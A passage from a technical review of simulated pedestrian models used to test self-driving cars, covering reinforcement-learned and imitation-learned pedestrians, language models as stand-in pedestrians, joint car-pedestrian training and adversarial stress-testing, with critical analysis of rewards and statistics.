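The two simulated road users in the Leeds study interacted only with each other, on a single lane. Wang, Ebel and colleagues wanted a pedestrian model that could handle several lanes of traffic and run directly in the CARLA simulator. They trained it on a CARLA town map with two- and four-lane roads and 35 to 45 vehicles, whose target speeds ranged from 20 to 50 km/h. Each attempt started at a randomly chosen crosswalk and lasted up to a minute.

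The simulated pedestrian detects up to two vehicles approaching in each lane, the nearest ones within 70 metres. A Kalman filter estimates their position, speed and acceleration from noisy distance readings. Every 0.3 seconds, the pedestrian chooses to stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3.0 m/s or step back at 2.0 m/s. Each change of action takes effect after a variable delay that averages 0.35 seconds.

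The researchers set the rewards by hand:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching the far side | +40 |
| Being hit | −120 |
| Each tenth of a second | −0.02 |
| Coming within 3 metres of a vehicle without being hit | −3 |
| Running | −0.5 |
| Stepping back | −0.1 |
| Each 1% of the crossing completed | +0.05 |

Suppose she is standing at a road with two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide. Three cars are coming in the near lane at 36 km/h, at distances of 40, 62 and 85 metres, and one in the far lane at the same speed is 60 metres away. One decision then goes as follows:

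1. She registers the first two cars in the near lane and the one in the far lane. The car at 85 metres doesn't exist for her yet.
2. Her reading for the nearest car is 43 metres. The filter combines this with earlier readings and settles on 41 metres, at a steady speed of about 35 km/h.
3. A neural network receives these estimates, along with her own speed, the time elapsed, the number of lanes and how far she still has to go. From training, it has learned which action tends to earn the most in situations like this one. It picks "walk".
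4. For about a third of a second nothing happens, and the nearest car comes 3.5 metres closer. Then she starts to walk.
5. Her next decision comes 0.3 seconds after the first, often before she has moved. If the nearest car now seems to be speeding up, she can still change her mind.

If she keeps walking, she leaves the near lane after 3.3 seconds, and the first car arrives at 4 seconds. The car in the far lane arrives at 6 seconds, when she is just out of its path but well within 3 metres of it. She would have earned about 44 points for crossing at this pace without a near miss, but she loses at least 3 for being so close to the car. She might score higher by running the last part, or by pausing between the lanes to let the far car pass, though no rule requires her to do either.

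### Ten crossing behaviours

Wang, Ebel and colleagues checked whether ten behaviours known from studies of real pedestrians appeared in the simulation. To test the behaviours that depend on traffic density, they ran 6,000 episodes and sorted them into low, medium and high density. They tested the others in controlled encounters, mostly with 100 runs per condition. Where they report the change in odds from one density level to the next, the table includes it.

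| What people do | What the simulated pedestrian did |
|---|---|
| Hesitate more at the kerb in dense traffic | Odds multiplied by 11.7 |
| Accept a gap after waiting that they first refused | More and more runs ended in acceptance as time passed |
| Accept longer gaps more often | Same direction |
| Accept the same TTA more often in front of faster cars | Same direction |
| Start sooner when a yielding car approaches slowly | Same direction |
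| Start sooner when a yielding car stops further away | Same direction |
| Turn back more often in dense traffic | Odds multiplied by 2.8 |
| Run or step back more in dense traffic | Odds multiplied by 1.1 for running and 2.3 for stepping back |
| Cross in one go in light traffic, and lane by lane in dense traffic (counted as two) | Odds of crossing lane by lane multiplied by 2.3 |

One set of rewards produces all this, which is impressive because nobody wrote a rule for turning back or for crossing lane by lane. But some of the ten results are weaker than they look. The result for running could be due to chance. The last two are opposites, so if one goes up the other must go down. And any crossing interrupted by a stop or a backward step counts as lane by lane, even if the interruption happens in the middle of a lane.

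The test for impatience does not show that the pedestrian became more willing to cross as she waited. The researchers offered her the same gap repeatedly and plotted the share of runs in which she had accepted it so far, which can only rise. With a fixed 10% chance of accepting each gap, that share would be 10% after one gap, 19% after two and 27% after three. To show impatience, the chance of accepting would have to rise among the runs in which she was still waiting. Even then, the cause could be the one-minute limit on each attempt. She can see how much time has passed, and she loses the 40 points if the minute runs out. This gives her a reason, which people at a kerb don't have, to take risks near the end.

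The effect of a car's speed may also come from an artificial limit in the model, in which the simulated pedestrian sees only 70 metres. A car at 50 km/h with a TTA of 6 seconds is 83 metres away, so she treats the road as empty. A car at 30 km/h with the same TTA is 50 metres away, so she sees it. She would therefore accept more gaps in front of the faster car even if she judged every visible car perfectly.

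For most of the ten behaviours, the researchers compare the model with people only on the direction of the effect. For gap acceptance and yielding, they show human data alongside their own, and the trends agree but the timings differ. Matching the direction is a lenient standard. If people accept a gap in 20% of cases at one TTA and 60% at a longer one, a simulated pedestrian whose rate rises from 2% to 6% would meet it, despite stepping out only a tenth as often as people do in a driving test.

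The model also gives every simulated pedestrian the same eyesight, walking speed and rewards, so they differ only by chance. COMMOTIONS at least includes both bold and timid pedestrians, although its mix of individuals is untested.

### Fewer collisions than the AI walker

In 10,000 episodes of mixed traffic, the trained pedestrian reached the other side in 82.3%, failed to cross within a minute in 10.2% and was hit in 7.5%. Vehicles hit CARLA's AI walker in 23.3% of 2,000 runs in the same traffic, a difference far too large to be chance. On a map it had never been trained on, the trained pedestrian was hit in 9.5% of episodes, and in 8.2% after some further training there, so its skill does not depend on the streets where it first learned to cross.

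The lower collision rate is only weak evidence that the simulated pedestrian is closer to human data, though Wang, Ebel and colleagues take it as a sign of this. They trained the model on this map, in this kind of traffic, with a heavy penalty for being hit, so it should be hit less often than an untrained walker. A model could also avoid collisions without behaving like a human, for example by never leaving the kerb.

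The traffic also put the AI walker at a disadvantage. The researchers had switched off yielding to pedestrians so that the trained pedestrian could not learn to rely on it. Vehicles slowed only for signals, queues and one another. The AI walker checks for vehicles within 6 metres and then steps out, so at normal speeds it needs the driver to brake. The gap between the two pedestrians might be much smaller on a street where drivers yield.

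Because drivers in the training did not yield, the simulated pedestrian also learned that a slowing car has usually met a red light or a queue, not that a driver might be slowing for it. It can respond to braking, as the tests with yielding cars show, but it had no chance to learn that a half-step off the kerb can make a driver brake. When the researchers trained it further in slower, lighter traffic with drivers who yielded more, it hesitated less and ran or stepped back less often. Testers therefore have to choose how drivers behave in the pedestrian's training, and that choice may affect the results.

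A collision rate of 7.5% per crossing is far too high for a person. Someone who crossed four roads a day at that rate would be hit about twice a week. The rate is high partly because the simulated drivers never brake for pedestrians, and perhaps also because the simulated pedestrian can see only 70 metres. She needs nearly 12 seconds to walk across four lanes, but a car travelling at 50 km/h from just beyond that distance reaches her in about 5.

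The rewards also permit a good deal of risk. Suppose that crossing now carries a probability $p$ of being hit, and that waiting 5 seconds would make it safe. Ignoring the smaller rewards, going now is worth $40(1-p) - 120p$, or $40 - 160p$. Waiting loses 1 point, so it is worth 39. The pedestrian should therefore go whenever $p$ is below 1 in 160. Training also discounts later rewards by 1% per step. If a step is one 0.3-second decision, waiting loses about 6 more points, and she should accept a risk of up to 4% to save 5 seconds.

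Hardly anyone would cross at that risk. Tripling the penalty for being hit would lower the acceptable risk to just under 2%, which is still reckless, and the simulated pedestrian would probably also start refusing gaps that real people take. Wang, Ebel and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of rewards shapes the behaviour, and suggest inferring some of the rewards from data on real people.

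## Can pedestrian behaviour be learned from recordings or by training alongside the car?

Some researchers train a pedestrian model to copy recorded road users. Others let a simulated pedestrian learn by interacting with a car that is learning to drive.

### Copying recorded road users

The simplest way to learn from recordings is behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to predict what a recorded person did next. Rahmani and colleagues give the quantity to minimise as

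$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is a recorded situation, $a_i$ is what the person did in it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, with adjustable numbers $\theta$. The function $\ell$ measures the error in each prediction, and training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average error over all $N$ examples.

The choice of $\ell$ greatly affects how simulated pedestrians cross. In the experiment by Tian, Markkula and colleagues, people crossed in 26% of trials with a 3-second gap. If the model predicts a walking speed and $\ell$ is the squared error, the best prediction is the average, so every simulated pedestrian facing that gap steps out at about a quarter of walking pace. If the model gives each possible movement a probability, the best prediction is a 26% chance of crossing and a 74% chance of waiting.

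Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026), a simulator for the company's driverless taxis, uses probabilities to predict how road users will move. Its designers cut recorded paths into short movements and kept 2,048 for each kind of road user, including pedestrians. At each update, the model receives everyone's recent movements and destinations, a map and the tested car's latest action, then predicts a movement for every road user. The simulator carries out these movements before the next update. A pedestrian can therefore wait if the car fails to slow down, unlike one in a replayed recording.

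By default, *Apollo World* always picks the most probable movement, so a pedestrian with a 26% chance of crossing would wait every time and one with a 75% chance would always go, much like a pedestrian with a fixed gap threshold. Testers can switch to random sampling and make road users more cautious or more aggressive. In busy scenes, the tested car's collision rate was 2.1% at the most cautious setting, 3.8% at the default and 15.6% at the most aggressive. To get a realistic collision rate, a tester would have to know which setting matches the people on a particular street.

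### Learning to react

A pedestrian model trained to imitate recordings learns only from situations that real people got into. In simulation, its own movements soon lead it into different ones. If it drifts slightly off a normal path, its next prediction is a little worse, and the errors can build up until it reaches a position that no one in the recordings was in.

Baidu therefore trains the model in three stages. The model first learns to copy recorded movements, then is trained on situations its own predictions led to, with the recording still as the target. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which penalises collisions, coming too close to others, crossing hard barriers, straying from the recorded path and moving too slowly. The penalty for a collision is ten times the penalty for drifting sideways from the recorded path.

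| After this stage | Average position error over 4 seconds | Collision rate | Collision rate with the tested car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.79 m | 1.60% | 0.34% |
| Practice on its own predictions | 0.74 m | 1.51% | 0.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 m | 0.60% | 0.07% |

Real road users seldom collide, so the drop in collisions probably makes ordinary traffic more realistic, even though the paths fit the recordings slightly less well. But the penalty for coming too close also discourages the tight crossings that real people make. *Apollo World* also checks each predicted movement and can hand control to a separate planner if that movement would cause a collision. Unless the tester turns this check off, it may replace the movement of a pedestrian about to walk into the car's path with a safer one.

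Such considerate road users can hide bad driving by the car. In a set of scenes where replayed traffic always led to a collision, reacting road users prevented it in 94%. Many of those collisions were presumably artefacts of replay, but in others the car may have made a mistake that another road user compensated for. Baidu also reports these results for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together, so a poor pedestrian model could go unnoticed.

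Short recordings also limit what a model can learn about pedestrians. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained a model in similar stages on about 487,000 scenes from a public Waymo dataset, each 9.1 seconds long, or about 1,200 hours of traffic in total. The model receives about one second of history and simulates the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. It therefore cannot distinguish someone who has waited at the kerb for half a minute from someone who has just stopped there, so it cannot learn whether waiting makes people bolder. Walking across four lanes also takes longer than 9.1 seconds, so no scene can show the whole crossing.

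### Few dangerous crossings

The main weakness of recordings is that they contain few dangerous crossings. For *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched 250,000 eleven-second scenes from six American cities. They found 2,404 critical encounters between pedestrians and ordinary vehicles, and 411 with the self-driving car that recorded the data. That is about one encounter per 89 scenes, in a dataset whose compilers had already selected the scenes. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* used even less data, with 1,875 one-second decision steps, or 31 minutes of behaviour.

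Adding more data of the same kind improves a model's handling of rare behaviour only slowly. Suppose one crossing in a thousand includes a sudden step back. A model that always predicts the person will keep walking is right in the other 999. Even if the model learns the correct probability, a simulator that picks the most probable movement will never show the step back. Baidu shows its model rare behaviours more often during training, which should help it reproduce them. But a model trained on too many steps back may also produce too many in a test.

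Another remedy is to train first on the few recorded conflicts and then in simulation. Pu and colleagues did this for the model whose videos viewers rated about as realistic as real encounters. They trained a car and a pedestrian on 336 recorded conflicts, then put both into CARLA, where the learned behaviour took over from the default controllers whenever a collision was less than 5 seconds away, and improved through trial and error. The finished model generated 198,157 encounters, about 590 for each real one. These cover more combinations of speed and distance, but the only evidence of how frightened people move is still the 336 recorded conflicts.

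Recorded behaviour also depends on which car the pedestrians faced. In the six-city data, Pu and colleagues found that pedestrians reacted faster to the self-driving car than to ordinary vehicles, and their simulated pedestrians gave way to it more often. People may have recognised it as a test car from its visible rooftop sensors, or it may have driven more gently. A pedestrian model trained on encounters with one car may therefore not accurately predict how people behave around another.

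### Language models as pedestrians

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, so they might make up for missing recordings. The best test so far is *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026), which had 20 people in Japan cross in front of a real self-driving car. The car approached at up to 20 km/h and either stopped or drove past. In some trials, it signalled what it would do with a light strip or a pair of animated eyes.

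The researchers also built 20 artificial counterparts of the participants. A language model turned each participant's answers about age, personality and views on self-driving cars into a short character description. A model that can process video then played that character, watching one-second clips of the approaching car and choosing after each whether to step forward or stop. In an early version that used the raw questionnaire answers instead, one character refused to cross at a green light, citing its low neuroticism score.

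On average, people started crossing after 5.07 seconds and the artificial pedestrians after 5.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the standard deviation was 1.67 seconds for people and only 0.72 for the artificial pedestrians. Starting at 3.4 seconds was therefore one standard deviation early for a person, but more than two and a half for an artificial pedestrian. As a result, the simulated crossings left out most of the early starters, the pedestrians a car is most likely to hit.

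The artificial pedestrians matched the participants on average, but not in every condition. They responded differently when the car with animated eyes stopped, and they sometimes walked backwards, which no participant did. Gui and colleagues conclude that such models can help plan a study with people but are unreliable for extreme or highly variable behaviour.

Other studies are further from producing a usable simulated pedestrian. Alam and Bazilinskyy (2025), in *Cross or Nah?*, had 13 models rate their willingness to cross from 0 to 100 based on images of a car, which involves no movement. Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, compared OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with human drivers merging into traffic, and urge caution about using the models in safety assessments. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do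 better, but nobody has yet shown that a language model reproduces the spread of human crossing decisions.

### Training a car and a pedestrian together

In joint training, a car and a pedestrian learn from rewards over thousands of encounters, so neither needs recordings. Trumpp, Bayerlein and Gesbert believed their 2021 paper, *Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, was the first to apply this method to a car and a pedestrian.

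Their car approached an unmarked crossing at 30 to 50 km/h, starting 1 to 5 seconds away, and the pedestrian chose whether to walk or wait at each step of a tenth of a second. Each lost 0.01 points per step and 10 points for a collision. Ignoring the discounting of later rewards, saving 5 seconds was worth half a point, so the pedestrian should accept up to a 5% risk of being hit to save that time.

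Trumpp and colleagues added random errors to what the pedestrian perceived, trained each version eight times and reported the median result. With typical errors of up to 10%, there were no collisions. The collision rate peaked at 0.125% with errors of 30%, then fell as the pedestrian's perception got worse. The pedestrian now stepped out recklessly and relied on the car to avoid a collision, which was easier for the car to handle because the behaviour was predictable. The researchers compare this to "crosswalk chicken", the idea that people will cross more boldly once they know that self-driving cars always stop.

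Real people may come to behave like this, but the researchers had no human data to check it against. They suspected that the simulated pedestrian resembled real people in other ways, such as setting off at once when the car was more than 45 metres away, but left the comparison to later work. Their results also show that the collision rate is a poor guide to the pedestrian's behaviour, since it fell as she became more reckless.

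### One car and twelve pedestrians

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained a car together with 12 pedestrians on a simulated map 120 metres square, with a crossroads, a T-junction and six crosswalks. The car can drive at up to 30 km/h, and each episode lasts at most 50 seconds. The team is based mainly at the University of Bern and includes two of the researchers behind the SDC-Alabaster study of how people judge simulated tests.

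A script plans the pedestrians' routes as the shortest path through a network of 40 points. The only thing a pedestrian learns is when to go and when to wait. If she goes, a random draw determines whether she uses a crosswalk or cuts across the road:

$$P(\text{jaywalk} \mid \text{go}) = 0.25\,\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the pedestrian's tendency to jaywalk, which the program draws uniformly at random between 0 and 1 at the start of each episode. The car cannot observe $\tau$.

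| | Pedestrian's reward | Car's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | +2 per metre towards the next point on her route | Points for getting closer to its goal |
| Arrival | +5 for each point reached | +50 |
| Collision | −25 | −50 |
| Caution | +0.3 for waiting near a fast-approaching car | Penalties for speeding near jaywalkers and occupied crosswalks |
| Driving | None | Penalties for leaving the lane or pointing the wrong way |

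Training ran for 655 million steps of a tenth of a second each, or about two years of simulated time. At the speed the researchers report, this takes roughly 20 minutes on one graphics card. They then tested each driving method in the same 500 episodes.

| Driving method | Reached its goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Random steering and acceleration | 11% | 25% |
| Constant speed, no steering | 23% | 39% |
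| Full throttle towards the goal | 35% | 33% |
| The same, with braking for pedestrians ahead | 33% | 35% |
| Learned alone, with scripted pedestrians | 65% | 20% |
| Learned together with pedestrians | 78% | 14% |

The first four methods are very weak baselines, so the useful comparison is between the two learned cars. Joint training cut collisions from 20% to 14%, a relative reduction of 30%. With 500 episodes per car, sampling error alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 7% to 47%. Results can also vary between training runs, and Aryan and colleagues, unlike Trumpp and colleagues, do not report repeated runs.

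The 30% combines a change of car with a change of pedestrians, because the car that learned alone faced scripted pedestrians who never wait. The researchers also tested the other two pairings:

| Collision rate | Pedestrians who always go | Pedestrians who learned to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Car that learned alone | 20% | 16% |
| Car that learned with pedestrians | 16% | 14% |

The car that learned alone had a collision rate 4 percentage points lower when it met the more patient, trained pedestrians, although its driving had not changed. Against those same pedestrians, the jointly trained car's rate was only 2 points lower than that, a difference that could be chance. Aryan and colleagues write that the 30% reduction holds even when the car that learned alone meets the trained pedestrians, but in their own figures the reduction is then an eighth.

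The evidence is stronger that joint training helped the car reach its destination. Among pedestrians who always go, the jointly trained car reached its goal in 76% of episodes, compared with 65% for the car that learned alone. The jointly trained car therefore did not avoid collisions just by standing still.

### Was jaywalking 11 times as dangerous?

Jaywalking made up 13% of crossings but accounted for 62% of collisions. The implied relative risk is

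$$\frac{0.62/0.13}{0.38/0.87} \approx 11$$

so a jaywalking crossing was about 11 times as likely to end in a collision as one at a crosswalk. A collision rate of 14% means about 70 collisions, of which some 43 involved jaywalkers. With numbers that small, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 7 to 18.

The 13% is an assumption of the simulation, since the average $\tau$ is 0.5 and a quarter of that is 12.5%. Aryan and colleagues also report that jaywalking rose from 3.2% among the quarter of pedestrians with the lowest $\tau$ to 21.6% among the quarter with the highest, but this too follows from the formula. The formula leaves out the car, so a pedestrian who is going to cross is as likely to jaywalk in front of an approaching car as on an empty road. Many real people would jaywalk in front of an approaching car only if they saw a long enough gap.

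If jaywalking caused most of the collisions, removing it should prevent most of them. The researchers varied how common jaywalking was, so this can be checked. The middle column is calculated from the 16% collision rate at the normal level of jaywalking, assuming that jaywalking stays 11 times as risky and that each episode ends at the first collision.

| Share of crossings that were jaywalking | Expected collision rate | Measured collision rate |
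|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 15% |
| 5% | 11% | 15% |
| 13% | 16% | 16% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% |
| 50% | 37% | 28% |

Without any jaywalking, the collision rate should have fallen by more than half, but it barely changed. The choice of pedestrians may partly explain the mismatch. The results at 13% match those for pedestrians who always go, while the 62% seems to come from tests with pedestrians who had learned to wait. Even so, the factor of 11 describes whom the car hit in one set of tests, and it is a poor guide to how many collisions would be prevented if everyone used the crosswalk.

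The car also drove faster near jaywalkers. Within 3 metres of one, it averaged 8.1 metres per second, close to its top speed, compared with 5.4 near people on crosswalks. Aryan and colleagues take this as a sign that it had not anticipated the jaywalkers, which is plausible. But the car could also have learned to slow down before crosswalks because they stay in the same place, and some may lie where it has to slow for a turn anyway.

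The definition of a collision adds some uncertainty. The program counts one whenever the centres of the car and a pedestrian come within 1.5 metres of each other, whatever the car's speed. Someone walking half a metre from the door of a stationary car 1.8 metres wide would count as hit. Aryan and colleagues plan to use a criterion that takes speed into account.

### Learning to avoid a car is different from learning to act like a person

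The rewards directly encourage the pedestrians to wait, although Aryan and colleagues describe the waiting as emergent. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 centimetres per step and earns 0.3 points for it. If the bonus for waiting near a fast car applies at every step, as it appears to, she earns as much by standing still, and a slower walker earns more by standing still than by walking. During training, the network that estimates future reward also counts the car's reward as half of the total. The pedestrians therefore learn partly to help the car reach its goal, which few real pedestrians care about.

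Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis review work on automated vehicles and pedestrians in *A Literature Review on Techniques for Describing and Modelling the Interaction*. They report that researchers consider joint training more realistic because both sides adapt, but that most studies rely on simulated data or virtual experiments. Wang, Dogar and Markkula did compare jointly trained pedestrians with recordings, but most of the improvement over behavioural cloning came from the human limits they added.

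Aryan and colleagues have not yet compared their simulated pedestrians with real ones. They present joint training as a way to generate difficult situations and do not claim that real people share a goal with the car. Developers can use the simulation to create as many encounters as they need between a car and pedestrians who cross in unexpected places. But these pedestrians cannot run, step back or choose their own route, and their lower collision rate is not evidence that they decide as people do.

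Joint training also adapts the pedestrians to one car. If that car always brakes early, they can learn to step out early, and a new version that brakes half a second later may hit them. Retraining the pedestrians for each version would make the versions harder to compare.

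## Must a pedestrian be realistic to expose a car's faults?

A tester who is only looking for faults may not need a realistic pedestrian. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph (40 km/h). A pedestrian who started 4 metres from the middle of the car's lane walked almost straight towards the road at 1.4 metres per second, and the car hit her. The driving software ignored people until they were in the road, which left it too little time to brake. Any pedestrian who walks in a straight line can expose this fault, and the remedy, making the software respond to people before they enter the road, would be the same however she had behaved.

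### The case for simple pedestrians

An emergency-braking test needs only a body in the road at a set time, and a pedestrian's reason for stepping out doesn't affect the braking. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019), in *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, simulated an encounter similar to one of Euro NCAP's, with a car driving at 9 metres per second (32 km/h). They took its stopping distance as 12 metres and counted a test as useful if a pedestrian entered the car's path between 12 and 21 metres ahead. The car could not have stopped in time for a pedestrian any closer.

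Realistic pedestrians seldom create situations this demanding for a car. Wang, Dogar and colleagues sampled 100 simulated pedestrians from the COMMOTIONS model and tried about 60 starting times for each, to find the one that gave the shortest post-encroachment time (PET). Only eight of the 100 had a PET below 1.5 seconds in any run, so most of the thousands of runs were little use for finding the car's limits.

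Scripted tests can also be repeated exactly after a software change, and so can random ones. Chance and colleagues placed their pedestrians at random but fixed the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so they compared every method from the same starting positions.

Replaying a pedestrian's movements exactly can still fail to reproduce the event the tester wants. Muktadir describes a recorded encounter on a four-lane, one-way road, in which a pedestrian walks towards a car's lane, turns away and then suddenly crosses in front of the car. If new software moves the car into another lane, the replayed pedestrian follows the same path and no longer crosses suddenly in front of it. Muktadir's solution, RePed, defines the pedestrian's path relative to the car and the lanes, so she still turns suddenly in front of the car. This preserves the encounter, but the test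 doesn't count the lane change in the car's favour, even though it may have been the right thing to do.

### Pedestrians designed to cause danger

A tester can use an adversarial pedestrian, one designed or trained to cause dangerous encounters, instead of waiting for them to happen. In *Suicidal Pedestrian* (2023), Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning in CARLA to train a pedestrian to collide with the car. They tried two objectives, one rewarding any collision and the other rewarding collisions at high speed. The pedestrian could move freely, and both it and the car could start almost anywhere, though the thesis version of the work limits the initial distance between them. Yang and colleagues used the pedestrian to find errors in two driving programs trained by imitation.

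In *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling*, Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated pedestrian. Their car drives at 7 metres per second and starts braking when a pedestrian on the road is within 10 metres. The pedestrian moves at 2 metres per second and chooses only its direction. When the researchers rewarded the pedestrian mainly for colliding, it learned to stay on the pavement, where it did not set off the brakes, until the car was too close to stop.

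They then rewarded her for the change in her momentum, as a rough measure of injury. Their formula simplifies to

$$r = 20\,\frac{m_p m_c}{m_p + m_c}\,(v_c - v_p)$$

where $m_p$ and $m_c$ are the masses of the pedestrian and the car, and $v_p$ and $v_c$ are their speeds in the direction the car is travelling. Walking straight at the car makes $v_p$ negative. At the car's full speed, this raises the difference from 7 to 9 metres per second and the reward by 29%. The trained pedestrian duly waited on the pavement, stepped out late and turned to meet the car head-on.

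The pedestrian succeeded partly because the simulated car has weak brakes. It slows at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 9.8 metres to stop. A car that reacts instantly and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, as hard as dry asphalt allows, needs 3.1 metres. If she steps out 6 metres ahead, the simulated car hits her, but the car with stronger brakes stops in time.

In 2022, Muktadir and Jim Whitehead designed a less extreme adversary, a jaywalker meant to create risky situations while moving only in ways a person could. Rules switch it between six states, and a version of the social force model controls its movement within each state.

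| State | What the jaywalker does |
|---|---|
| Initialising | Receives a start, a destination and a level of risk |
| Waiting | Stands at the roadside until she accepts a gap |
| Crossing | Walks towards her destination |
| Frozen | Stops in the road, as if she had panicked or dropped something |
| Survival | Retreats when a car is about to hit her |
| Finished | Has reached the other side |

The simulated pedestrian is more cautious at the kerb than its designers intended. They used a published gap-acceptance curve on which a pedestrian accepts a 6.6-second gap half the time, and tried to make the pedestrian take more risks by having it perceive each gap as 90% of its true length. But underestimating a gap makes a pedestrian less willing to cross, so the simulated one needs a 7.3-second gap to cross half the time. The young adults in an experiment by Tian, Markkula and colleagues needed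 about 4 seconds, though on a narrower road. A "risky" setting doubles the jaywalker's chance of crossing, and at the "extreme" setting the jaywalker never waits.

The simulated pedestrian causes more trouble once on the road. In 30 runs in CARLA, the pedestrian sometimes retreated partway across and so walked up to 20 metres to complete a 12-metre crossing. Muktadir and Whitehead set the rules by hand for these runs, but planned to use reinforcement learning to find the settings that cause the most danger.

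### Searching for the most likely failure

A pedestrian rewarded only for collisions has no reason to prefer ordinary movements to bizarre ones. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, gives her one by searching for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) expresses the objective as

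$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t \in E$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the search program's choice at that step, and $E$ is the set of failures, such as collisions.

Koren and colleagues used this method to find the fault at the crosswalk. Their search program controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. It receives these rewards:

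| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| A step before any collision | $-\log(1 + M)$ |
| A collision | 0 |
| The run ends without a collision | −10,000, and a further −1,000 for each metre between car and pedestrian |

$M$ measures how unusual the program's choice is under a simple model of the pedestrian. The large penalty pushes the program to cause a collision, and the small ones push it to do so with as little unusual behaviour as possible.

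In the pedestrian model, people on average keep their direction and speed. A failure therefore counts as "likely" if the pedestrian walks almost straight ahead, while stopping at the kerb to let the car pass counts as very unusual. Koren and colleagues note that the real probabilities could depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention.

Even with this crude model, the useful fault was easy to find. One search method found it in about 1.85 million simulation steps, compared with 491 million in a version where the pedestrian started 2 metres from the middle of the lane and had to turn towards the car to cause a collision.

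### How often does a pedestrian produce a useful test?

Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, compared six kinds of simulated pedestrian on a road much like the one Chance and colleagues had used. The road was straight and 99 metres long, with two lanes and a pavement on each side. Between one and five pedestrians started at random points on the pavements as the car drove along the road. As in the earlier study, a test was useful if someone entered the car's path while a collision was still avoidable. Each combination of pedestrian kind and number had five runs of 100 tests.

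| Pedestrian | How she acts | Useful tests, one pedestrian | Useful tests, five pedestrians | Computing time, one pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Moves at random or repeats her last action | 3.8% | 22.8% | 0.7 ms |
| Constrained random | Starts crossing at a random moment | 5.6% | 29.8% | 0.7 ms |
| Proximity | Starts crossing when the car is near | 11.2% | 38.6% | 2.8 ms |
| Election | Same trigger, but only one of the group crosses | 11.2% | 34.0% | 2.8 ms |
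| Q-learning | Learns by reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 40.2% | 5.0 ms |
| Model predictive control | Plans ahead to minimise a cost | 14.1% | 37.0% | 10.3 ms |

The planning pedestrian, Franco-Vivo's own design, minimises

$$w_1\int_0^T \lVert P(t)-C(t)\rVert\,dt + w_2\int_0^T I\big(P(t)\in R\big)\,dt + w_3\,N_{\text{turns}}$$

where $P$ is her position, $C$ the car's position, and $R$ the road. $I$ is 1 while she is on the road and 0 otherwise, $N_{\text{turns}}$ counts her changes of direction, and the weights $w$ set how much each part matters. In other words, she tries to stay close to the car, spend little time on the road and avoid zigzagging. Nothing in the formula makes her afraid of the car.

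The results support using simple scripts. With one pedestrian, a distance trigger produced about three times as many useful tests as random movement, and the more sophisticated methods did only a few percentage points better than the trigger. The difference between Q-learning and planning could be due to chance. With five pedestrians, even pedestrians moving at random produced a useful test more than a fifth of the time.

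If the computing times are per test, a useful test takes about 13 milliseconds with the constrained random pedestrian and 73 milliseconds with the planning one. When a test also includes simulated sensors and full driving software, the pedestrian's computing time makes little difference, and a higher share of useful tests matters more.

Behaviour coverage means how much variety a set of tests contains. Franco-Vivo counted the different situations that arose (situation coverage) and the different actions the pedestrians took (action coverage). The random pedestrian had by far the highest action coverage because she moves erratically, so a tester who tried only to maximise coverage would choose pedestrians who wander about. When there are few pedestrians, successful tests also score lower on situation coverage, because each test ends as soon as it becomes useful, leaving less time for new situations.

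Franco-Vivo concludes that the planning pedestrian behaves most naturally, but bases this on a score built into the simulator. In Chance and colleagues' version of that score, a pedestrian loses one point for each step and five for each step on the road, and gains 100 for producing a useful test. A high score therefore mainly shows that the pedestrian produced a useful test quickly. Neither study compares its pedestrians with real people. Franco-Vivo's tests also end before the car has to respond, so they can't show which pedestrian would reveal the most faults.

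### Collisions that reveal no fault

The main objection to adversarial pedestrians is that developers learn nothing from many of the collisions these pedestrians cause. In two of their three set-ups, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian and found nothing in the car to correct. In a similar search in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the pedestrian adjusts her speed so that she enters the street and hits the car just as it passes.

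In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues used the method on two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk and collected 25 failures. Pedestrians caused all 25, typically by running towards a car that had already stopped. The researchers then added a reward for failures unlike those already found. Pedestrians caused 15 of the second set of 25, but in four the leading car did not brake enough for someone on the crosswalk, and in six the second car followed too closely. The cars' ten failures may point to faults the developers can correct.

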